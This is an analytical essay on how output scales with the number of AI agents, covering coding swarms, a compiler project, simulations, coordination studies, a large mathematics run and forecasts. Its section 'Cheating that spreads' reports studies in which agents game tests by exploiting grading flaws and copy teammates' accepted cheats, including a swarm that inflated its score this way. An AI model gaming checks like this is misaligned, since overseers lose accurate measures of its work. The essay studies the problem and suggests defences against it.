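C(N) is the output of N workers relative to that of one worker. The constant a measures contention, or waiting for something that only one worker can use at a time, such as a lock on a file. The constant b measures the work of staying consistent. It multiplies N(N − 1) because each of the N workers has to stay consistent with the N − 1 others. When b = 0, the formula is Amdahl's law with s = a.

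The table shows the output with a = 0.05, first without and then with a small consistency cost:

| Agents | Output if b = 0 | Output if b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 0.95 |

In the last column, output peaks near ten agents, and a hundred agents produce less than one agent does. At three agents, the two columns differ by only about 5%, which would be very hard to detect in a real project, so a small pilot is little help in predicting where a large team's output will peak. Output peaks at √((1 − a)/b) agents, so a harness that cuts b to a quarter doubles the best team size.

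### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, the coding tool company Cursor published the results of running hundreds of agents on single projects. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first design in which all agents had equal status. They claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same one. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or crashed while holding it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

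This figure comes from a single team size, so the Universal Scalability Law can't separate the effect of waiting from that of mutual interference. Suppose twenty agents did the work of 2.5. If waiting caused all of the lost output, then b = 0 and a = 0.37, and the extra agents added little but did no harm. If mutual interference caused all of it, then a = 0 and b = 0.018, and a team of seven would have produced 3.9 times as much as one agent, far more than the team of twenty. Lin's account points mostly to waiting, since the agents spent most of their time on it.

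The second design let agents read freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but with nobody in charge the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe edits. The third design separated the roles. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker finished its assigned task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Lin also tried an integrator agent responsible for quality and resolving conflicts, but removed it because it held up the others.

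Organized as planners and workers, hundreds of agents ran at once for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) puts the number of parallel agents in the thousands. Lin mentions using trillions of tokens but doesn't give a cost. Even at ten cents per million tokens, each trillion would cost $100,000. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Fortune (2026) that the browser was better than anything earlier models could have made, but that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today."

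Going from twenty agents stuck in a queue to hundreds working at once was largely the result of changing the harness. So a and b depend on the harness as well as the model, and extrapolating a curve measured under the first design would have given badly wrong predictions for the third. But Lin doesn't say how much each worker contributed under the third design, and hundreds of busy workers could have produced no more than a few dozen would have without interference.

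Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that Cursor's next experiment, in July 2026, gave an old and a new version of its swarm harness the same task, models and time. The agents had to write the database program SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without the original code, the tests or internet access. After four hours, the new swarms passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, while the old ones passed between 11% and 77%. Every new swarm eventually passed the whole suite.

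The two runs that used Grok 4.5 for every role show what had changed:

| | Old harness, paused before two hours | New harness, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages the code was divided into | 54 | 9 |

In the new harness, a neutral agent resolves conflicts, and workers can flag a file that has grown too large so that another agent splits it up. Planners had sometimes built the same component in different ways, so their prompts now require them to ensure that each design question is settled in only one part of the project. Agents also record decisions in shared documents, which keeps planners from repeatedly undoing each other's changes to the same files. All these changes reduce b in the formula.

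The old Grok swarm also changed the code about 70 times as fast as the new one, so ranking the two by activity would have put the worse one first. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output. With Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model as worker, both versions passed the whole suite, but the old one used 64,305 lines for the database engine and the new one used 9,908.

The choice of models affected cost more than quality. The new swarms cost between $1,339, with Opus 4.8 planners and cheap worker models, and $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Cursor also tried GPT-5.6 Sol but left it out because it reacted very differently to the same prompts and went into runaway spirals.

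These runs varied only the harness and the models, so they don't show how a smaller team or a single agent would have done. Lin suspects that swarms succeed more because each agent has a small, clean context than because the agents work in parallel. If so, a single agent that kept its context equally clean might do nearly as well, but more slowly.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a smaller team whose costs are much better documented. In early 2026, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000, or about $10 per session.

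The agents had no orchestrator. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, which served as a lock. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git forced the second to choose another. After finishing a task, the agent merged its changes with everyone else's, and a new session began with an empty context. Conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. Locks had failed at Cursor but worked here, perhaps because each one covered a single task and left the other agents free to claim theirs.

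At first the work was easy to divide because hundreds of tests were failing and each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile. Progress stopped when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel was a single task that the agents couldn't divide, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

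Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agent could narrow it down further. This let different agents find different bugs.

The useful size of the team fell from 16 to about one and rose again within a single project, while the model stayed the same. The serial share of the work in Amdahl's law changed because the tests changed. Before the new test, the agents had to find the kernel's bugs one at a time because each bug hid the next. A curve fitted during the first phase would not have predicted the stall.

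The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a working Linux on three kinds of processor, along with the databases SQLite and Redis and the game Doom. It had no 16-bit code generator small enough to start Linux on x86 processors, so it called GCC for that step. Its own assembler and linker, which do the last stages of the translation, were still buggy. Even with all optimizations turned off, GCC produced more efficient programs. Toward the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several limitations without full success. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, comparing the compiler to "a competent textbook implementation".

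Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, points out that Cursor and Anthropic both chose products that already had detailed specifications. Carlini's team could also use GCC to get the right answer for any file. A company writing something new has neither, and its agents would probably spend more time on decisions that affect everyone's work.

### A simulation and one programmer's records

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates the same large project with 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents, because running it for real each time would be expensive. The simulation represents a task as a graph of steps, and an agent can start a step only when all the steps it depends on are finished. Chai first simulates one agent working through the graph, since a single agent's progress over a long run is fairly predictable, and then simulates swarms. In a standard swarm, whenever an agent runs out of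 steps it can do, a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step.

The graphs simulate a search for a good recipe for training an AI model. A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers, starting from a single baseline recipe. Each new step varies a step from the layer above, and steps that improved on their predecessors get more variations. A little under half of the new steps also merge in changes from other steps. The value of a step is the value of its best predecessor plus a random change. Five in six variations are improvements near the start, but only one in three is in the deepest layer. The time a step takes rises with depth, from 1 unit to 10.

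Chai fitted four constants for how the graph branches and merges to two real graphs from internal experiments. One experiment was a search for a way to train language models, and the other was a search for a way to train image generators. The simulated graphs resemble the real ones in how many predecessors a step has and how unevenly variations cluster. The best recipe was at 94% and 92% of the full depth in the real graphs, compared with 94% and 88% in the simulated ones.

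The simulation scores a swarm on coverage, which is the share of steps finished, and on best score, which is the highest value among the finished steps. Chai concludes that, under suitable conditions, simulation can roughly estimate the best structure for a swarm and its scaling law.

The published settings imply that a large swarm can raise coverage very quickly, while the last improvements in the best score still require a long chain of slow steps. Ignoring random variation, a typical graph contains about 3,000 units of work, and the chain from the baseline to the deepest layer takes 93.5 units, so no swarm can finish the graph more than about 33 times as fast as one agent. A huge swarm could finish the upper half of the graph, which contains about 80% of the steps, within about 30 units. The best recipe is at 94% of the depth and takes at least 84 units.

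The best score also depends on whether the search started in a promising direction. On Chai's scale, the best recipe in a typical graph scores about 0.83, and one graph in six contains a recipe that scores 0.95. If four groups of agents each explored a separate graph to the end, there is a 52% chance that at least one would find a 0.95 recipe. Someone who cares about the best score and already has a large swarm might therefore do better to start a second, independent search than to add agents to the first.

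The simulation is calibrated on only two graphs. Both come from searches for training recipes, where one experiment seldom breaks another, so they may not represent work on a shared codebase well.

Khailo's records cover only his own programming. His net output rose from about 14,700 lines of code a month, when he wrote by hand, to about 70,400 with roughly four agents. He then used the Universal Scalability Law to forecast the effect of doubling the number of agents, which goes well beyond his records. He set a = 0.12, based on the share of time he spent planning and reviewing, and b = 0.032. With these values, the formula gives 2.29 times one agent's output for four agents and 2.20 times for eight, so he concluded that eight agents would lower his monthly output to about 67,000 lines.

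Khailo has not tried eight agents, and the conclusion depends on the value of b, which he set by hand. With a = 0.12, eight agents outproduce four whenever b is below 0.0275, and at b = 0.01 they would produce about 87,000 lines a month. His records also don't include a period with exactly one agent, whose output is the formula's unit.

Khailo's agents don't share a codebase either. He runs one in each of four separate repositories, so they can't interfere with one another's files, and b represents only the overhead of switching his own attention between them. His estimate is about how many agents one person can supervise, so it has little bearing on Cursor's swarms, where planners and a judge took over most of the supervision.

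A power law would give a more hopeful forecast than the Universal Scalability Law because output under a power law never declines as agents are added. Clark (2026) summarizes an analysis by Toby Ord in *Import AI 475* in which four agents needed about twice as many total tokens as one agent to reach the same performance, so they could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is equivalent to giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

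### How coordination changes with team size

Anthropic varied the number of agents from 10 to 80 in its August 2026 experiments. Each swarm had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. The agents proposed changes to the shared code as pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests that got merged fell steeply as the swarm grew. At 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them.

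Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

All the games were bad, so the experiment can't show how quality depends on team size. It does show that coordination can get much worse between 10 and 80 agents, and that a newer model can remove most of the decline, sometimes by avoiding cooperation. Similar agents tend to duplicate one another's choices. In an early version, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time created a code branch with the same name.

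The results were better on a task that needs little coordination. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws while sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, at a roughly constant rate. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The collaborating agents found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of their flaws were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so running both found flaws that either would have missed alone.

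*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different person and have to share something. In one of its four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers' agents draw on a token budget that is too small for all their jobs. Even when the agents could send messages, teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a coordinator, a single agent that handles everyone's requests, achieved 64%.

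Many agents in the larger teams never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents dropped from 2.6 to 1.6. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, but the average number of active agents rose slightly, to about four. The tasks also differed between team sizes, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size. They are still a good reason to record the number of active agents as well as the team size.

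In another environment, which resembles ordinary software work, four agents each try to fix a bug and merge the fix before a deadline, but the machines that test the code can't get through all four in time. Teams of Opus 5 merged fixes worth 81% of the achievable value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. The teams did worse mostly because they didn't put the most valuable fixes first. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead, gave every agent the order of priority and had the lead drop the last fix, the team reached 97%. In the shared-budget environment, a lead told to rank jobs by value helped teams with four or eight users beat the coordinator, but this did not hold for the largest teams.

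More communication doesn't always help, either. In a simulated clinic where agents compete for appointments, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time when they could read shared notes but not send messages, and 69.5% of the time when they could send messages.

Unlike Cursor's or Carlini's agents, these agents had no common goal, so their failures are partly failures to compromise. But running any large team takes many tokens. A single pass through 74 of the scenarios with Opus 5 teams processes about 3.4 billion tokens, more than Carlini's agents used to build a whole compiler. This helps explain why so few experimenters test many team sizes with enough repetitions to fit a curve.

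### Cheating that spreads

Scores can also rise with team size because larger teams cheat more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a wrong answer in one visible test, so no correct program could pass. The agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete.

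When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier programs, which the system had labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. For the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and three raised it to 100%.

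Team size matters because a larger team is more likely to contain a first cheat. As an illustration, let each agent have a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, and let everyone then see all teammates' accepted work. If 94% of those who see a cheat copy it and 4% of the others cheat anyway, the second round looks like this:

| Agents on the team | Chance that a given agent sees a cheat | Agents that "solve" the impossible problem |
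|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 7% |
| 4 | 20% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 64% |
| 64 | 99% | 93% |

Even on problems that no agent can solve, someone who looked only at the visible tests would see a smooth scaling curve that levels off near 100%, like the S-curves researchers fit to genuine progress.

Vaid's results are better evidence for the mechanism than for these exact numbers. Large teams alone did not lead to cheating. Only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall share of cheats at 12%.

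Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented further cheating, since a rejected cheat still shows agents that read the record how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

The effect varies enormously between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) describes a similar result from a much less formal test. In 200 runs of Claude Code on a codebase that already contained an approved cheat, no agent copied the cheat, though none removed it either. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. About four fifths of Vaid's 20,111 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the first cheat was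 planted in most of the experiments.

In a Google DeepMind swarm of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, one cheat spread among the agents and inflated their score until they had "solved" all 34 remaining problems, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Proof checkers are the best verifiers available, but agents can still cheat by attacking the software around them.

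To rule out this explanation, an experimenter has to score teams of every size on tests the agents can't see, and check their work for shortcuts. Vaid advises accepting a program into the shared record only after it has passed hidden tests. Cursor's SQLite runs had much of this protection, because the agents never knew the grading suite existed and people at Cursor reviewed the code after each run.

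## OpenAI's 10,000-agent run on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, about 10,000 agents at OpenAI solved a famous problem in mathematics. The teams in earlier experiments were all smaller, and forecasters have begun to draw conclusions about even larger teams from this run. But it was a single success on one problem, and OpenAI changed much more than the number of agents.

### The problem and the run

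The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time. The official statement has four versions, each a claim to be proved. Versions A and B are that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, while C and D are that a fluid pushed by some smooth force can blow up.

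OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved statements C and D. On September 1, OpenAI started agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others, using an internal model that was still in training. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. The group that found the proof ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, puts the Lean version at about 230,000 lines and considers the forced problem much easier than the unforced one.

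In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison (2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with Bubeck's estimate. These two calculations exclude the tokens the agents read, which OpenAI did not report.

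### How much the agents communicated

While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents worked for all 88 hours, the averages are:

- 130 billion tokens / 10,000 agents = 13 million tokens per agent
- 13 million tokens / 316,800 seconds = 41 tokens per second
- 2.7 million messages / (10,000 agents × 88 hours) = 3 messages per agent per hour

The agents therefore wrote about 48,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, for every message they sent. In the debates described earlier, each agent read all the other agents' answers before every revision. OpenAI's agents seem to have worked mostly alone and reported to one another occasionally, which would have kept coordination overhead low.

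Few agents can have read any one message, because if every message had gone to the whole group, each agent would have received more than eight per second. If each message had gone to ten agents, each agent would have received about one every two minutes. OpenAI doesn't say how many agents received each message or how long the messages were, and agents could also have shared information in other ways, such as through files.

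The hourly averages may be too low. OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes partway through, after a smaller group had spent about 50 hours on a related problem. If that smaller group started on the first day, many of the 10,000 may have worked on Navier–Stokes for only about 38 hours. Those agents would then have averaged 95 tokens a second and seven messages an hour, with the same ratio of tokens to messages.

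Very little of this writing can have ended up in the proof. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), by mathematicians at Fudan University, is about 120 pages long. At roughly 1,000 tokens a page, that is about a millionth of what the agents wrote. The rest must have included calculations, dead ends, checks and much duplication. Many agents can search for an approach at once, but they can do so without communicating.

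### What one success can show

Suppose that the agents had worked independently, and that each had the same chance of finding the proof in the time available. The chance that at least one of them succeeds would be:

| Chance for a single agent | Group of 100 | Group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

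The success of 10,000 agents fits any of the first three rows well. In the first row, 9,900 of the agents were unnecessary, and in the third, a group of 100 would almost certainly have failed. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only per-agent chances below about 1 in 200,000. The run also fits the explanation that no agent could have found the proof alone and the group succeeded by combining its members' ideas.

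OpenAI has not published a smaller run on the same problem. The closest comparison is its work on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Some journalists reported 1,000 agents, but OpenAI reported nearly 100 in its post. If each agent wrote at the same 41 tokens a second, together they produced about 740 million tokens, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total.

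OpenAI's successes with 100 agents on Euler and 10,000 on Navier–Stokes don't show how performance scales with the number of agents. We don't know whether 100 agents would have failed on Navier–Stokes, or whether 10,000 would have solved Euler any faster. The second success also depended on the first, because OpenAI gave the Euler solution to the agents it moved to Navier–Stokes.

### What else changed during the run

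Partway through the run, OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model, but it doesn't say how long before the proof this happened. The model may have mattered more than the number of agents. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems by September 21.

Staff also steered the search. They decided that Navier–Stokes had become the most promising problem, encouraged groups to try different approaches, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to others. "Our role was like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups," OpenAI's Dan Roberts said in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The group of 10,000 agents that found the proof received such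 guidance, so it benefited from other agents' work and from human judgment about which ideas to spread.

Any estimate of returns also has to include the failures. Six Millennium problems were open at the time, and the agents solved one. Counting the tokens for all the problems raises the cost of that solution from $6.5 million to $15 million. However, the other five didn't get an equal trial, because OpenAI took agents away from them. According to Liu, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of one of the five, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. He had found the proof by working with Claude.

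Some of the agents may have been trying to prove a false statement, which no number of agents could do. Liu also reports that in November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof that fluids can blow up without an outside force, although they have not yet released its numerical part. If the proof holds, at least one of versions A and B is false.

Buckmaster and Alpöge are also central to a dispute over OpenAI's result, parts of which affect what we can learn about scaling from the run. OpenAI began the effort after hearing a rumor, which it later connected to the pair, that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The pair had in fact used AI models to solve the forced Euler problem. Even without details, such a rumor is useful because it makes a large search look much more likely to succeed. Willison asks whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists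 could now lead others to spend millions of dollars trying to publish one first.

OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. If the data helped, some of the success came from better training rather than from using more agents.

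According to Quanta Magazine, both AI efforts relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already made a version of the Euler equations blow up under a force that was not smooth. Their method stacks infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow, and the remaining difficulty was to keep the combined force smooth. The run is therefore evidence about finishing a promising line of research, and 10,000 agents might achieve much less on a problem without one.

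### Other proofs from 2026

Most of OpenAI's later results came from single agents. In October, the company released 372 results from the same model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The table compares the agents and human input behind several results:

| Result | Agents | Human input during the search | Time |
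|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force | about 10,000 | Staff moved agents and passed on insights | 88 hours |
| Euler without a force | nearly 100 | None described | about 50 hours |
| Most of the 372 October results | 1 each | None after the prompt | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro compute each |
| New proof of the Hartshorne conjecture | a team called Pharos | None | 20 hours |

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced math* that each October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. The average agent in the Navier–Stokes group wrote 13 million, which is within that range. Measured in tokens, the run was therefore like 10,000 of the October single-agent attempts, with some communication added.

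The October model produced a result for about 9% of its problems. If failed attempts used as much compute as successful ones, each result took about 11 times the three hours listed once failures are included. Even so, at 20 million tokens per attempt, the Navier–Stokes token budget would have been enough for 6,500 attempts and about 600 results at the October rate. Many small runs are a better way to get a large number of results. A control run would have shown whether they could also have solved Navier–Stokes.

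Earlier releases gave even less information about failures. In August, OpenAI published ten proofs by an early version of Astra, each using less than $2,000 worth of tokens. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge said the public Claude Fable model reproduced about half of the ten within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Reruns like this show how much of the original setup a result needed.

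Liu's notes include a few direct comparisons between a model and a team built on it. Pharos, an open-source system modeled on a research group, found its proof of the Hartshorne conjecture using GPT-6 Astra, which had failed on its own even with expert guidance. Danus, an earlier system whose agents share a record of verified facts, took about five days to solve a combinatorics problem that GPT-5.5 Pro could not. But Liu helped develop both systems and selected the examples, and the teams may have used far more compute than the models alone. Some of the benefit probably comes from checking, as it did for coding agents. Rethlas, a simple loop in which one agent writes proofs and another checks them, found a correct proof in 44 minutes where GPT-5.5 Pro had produced a wrong one.

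Human involvement varies just as widely. For a related result about flow through porous materials, Buckmaster's group supplied the ideas for adapting an existing proof and left the delicate bookkeeping to Claude and Codex, according to *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026). A mathematician who rejects a bad approach early may save more work than a thousand extra agents could do, so we can learn little about what the agents contributed by comparing agent counts across these proofs.

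### Runs that would measure a curve

An experiment on the effect of agent count would keep the model, prompts, tools and running time fixed, keep staff out of the search, and vary only the size of the group. The same number of agents working without communication would be a better control than a single agent with the whole group's token budget, because the single agent would need 100 years to write 130 billion tokens at 41 tokens a second.

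At 13 million tokens per agent and Astra's public price, each agent costs about $650. For each problem, the experimenter could run communicating groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, plus 1,000 independent agents, whose results would also show how often smaller numbers of independent agents succeed. These runs would cost about $1.4 million per problem, or $14 million for ten problems, slightly less than the list price of OpenAI's whole September effort. The experimenter could then use the results to forecast how groups of 10,000 would perform. Testing that forecast would cost another $6.5 million per problem.

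Ten problems would give only a rough curve, since groups with a true success rate of 50% could easily solve as few as three or as many as seven. The roughly 3,600 problems that produced no result in October would make a cheaper and larger test. An experimenter could draw 100 at random and give each to a group of ten agents and to ten agents working independently. Even at $1,000 per agent, the top of Leech and colleagues' range, this would cost about $2 million. The independent agents are essential because a single agent would solve some of these problems on a second attempt.

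The Navier–Stokes problem is no longer suitable because its proof is public. New agents could find the proof online, and newer models may have learned it in training.

OpenAI could also publish more about the runs it has already completed. Constantin reports that an independent panel of mathematicians advising the company has asked AI labs to disclose the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. For the September run, the most useful addition would be a list of all the groups, including the unsuccessful ones, with each group's size, starting time and the insights it received from other groups. The groups varied in size, so the list would give at least some evidence of whether larger groups got further.

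## Forecasts built on very large numbers of agents

Some forecasts of AI progress assume millions or billions of agents, far more than the 10,000 that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem. These forecasts combine an estimate of how many agents the world's chips can run with an assumption about how much each extra agent adds. Data on chip production can support the estimate, but forecasters have much less evidence for the assumption, which is a scaling law in the number of agents.

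### How many agents the chips could run

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the supply of agents from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits the production of AI chips. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use the shipments projected for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to NVIDIA's GB300 could be made. They then multiply by the number of agents one chip can run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code as one agent.

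Running day and night on today's most capable models, the agents would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them, so this implies roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

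These figures assume that all the chips run agents. Delays in building data centers could leave some chips idle, and developers also need chips for training and experiments. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. If only that share ran agents, the number of top-tier agents would fall to between 7 million and 33 million. At current prices, even 20% of the compute would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, but leading developers' revenue will reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold annually, so many of the agents may have no paying work.

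The number of agents per chip also depends on how fast each one has to run. *All articles* describes a hardware benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that replays real coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve while meeting set performance targets. Looser targets would allow more agents on the same chips, but each would get less done in an hour.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that growth by combining chip sales with an index of how well chips run models. Over the same year, raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of it came to support about 1.8 times as many agents. Epoch also estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as a faster drop than for any other transformative technology. Multiplying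 the 13 by the 4.6 would count the effect of better chips twice. The falling cost also applies to a fixed level of performance, so it helps little with a problem that last year's models could never solve.

### From agents to research progress

A million agents will not do a million times as much research as one. Some will repeat each other's work, and some steps have to wait for others. The economist Charles Jones allowed for such losses among human researchers in the 1990s by giving their number an exponent, λ (lambda):

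research input = N^λ

If λ is 1, nothing is lost, and if λ is 0, extra researchers add nothing. Values in between give very different results for large groups:

| Agents (N) | Worth, if λ = 0.7 | Worth, if λ = 0.4 | Worth, if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 631 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 15,849 | 251 | 4 |
| 100 million | 398,107 | 1,585 | 6 |

Uncertainty about λ affects a forecast much more than uncertainty about the number of agents. Li and Bye's estimate of the number of top-tier agents spans a factor of five, which changes the research input by a factor of 1.9 if λ is 0.4. With 100 million agents, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the research input by a factor of 250. If λ is 0.1, a 4.6-fold increase in agent capacity over a year adds only 16% to the research input.

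In models of automated AI research, a related number, r, often determines whether AI systems could improve AI software fast enough to keep speeding up their own improvement with a fixed stock of chips. *The AI explosion might never happen* explains that r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, and that progress accelerates without new chips only if r is above 1. It quotes one forecaster who gives that acceleration a probability of roughly 65%.

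A simple growth model shows how r and λ are related:

growth rate of software = c × N^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of the software, c is a constant, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If better software lets the same chips run proportionally more agents, N is proportional to A, and growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. In this model, r equals λ / β.

When the number of researchers and the level of software both grow at steady rates, software grows λ / β times as fast as the number of researchers, so past growth shows only this ratio, r, and not λ itself. A λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5 would fit the same history as a λ of 0.12 with a β of 0.1, because both give an r of 1.2. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a thousandfold, progress would at first be 63 times as fast in the first case and 2.3 times as fast in the second.

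These forecasts concern a sudden jump in the number of researchers. To estimate λ, a forecaster has to use judgment, borrow a figure from human research, or find a period when the number of researchers changed abruptly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence for increasing returns to AI software research, and argues that both sides of the debate rely on weak data and misspecified models.

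### The case for small returns

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents mainly lets AI solve many problems sooner. It does much less to increase the difficulty of the problems AI can solve, and that gain may stop altogether. Chai similarly distinguished the share of steps a swarm finishes from the best result it reaches. In Naam's view, even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

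The essay's main charts compare measured gains with those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion. One chart goes up to 100 agents, and the other extrapolates to a billion, where the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger. On the second chart, Naam scales each curve so that its gain from 1 to 10 agents equals one unit. A log-linear trend then reaches 2 units at 100 agents and 9 units at a billion, while a power law with λ = 0.4 reaches 3.5 units at 100 agents and about 2,600 at a billion.

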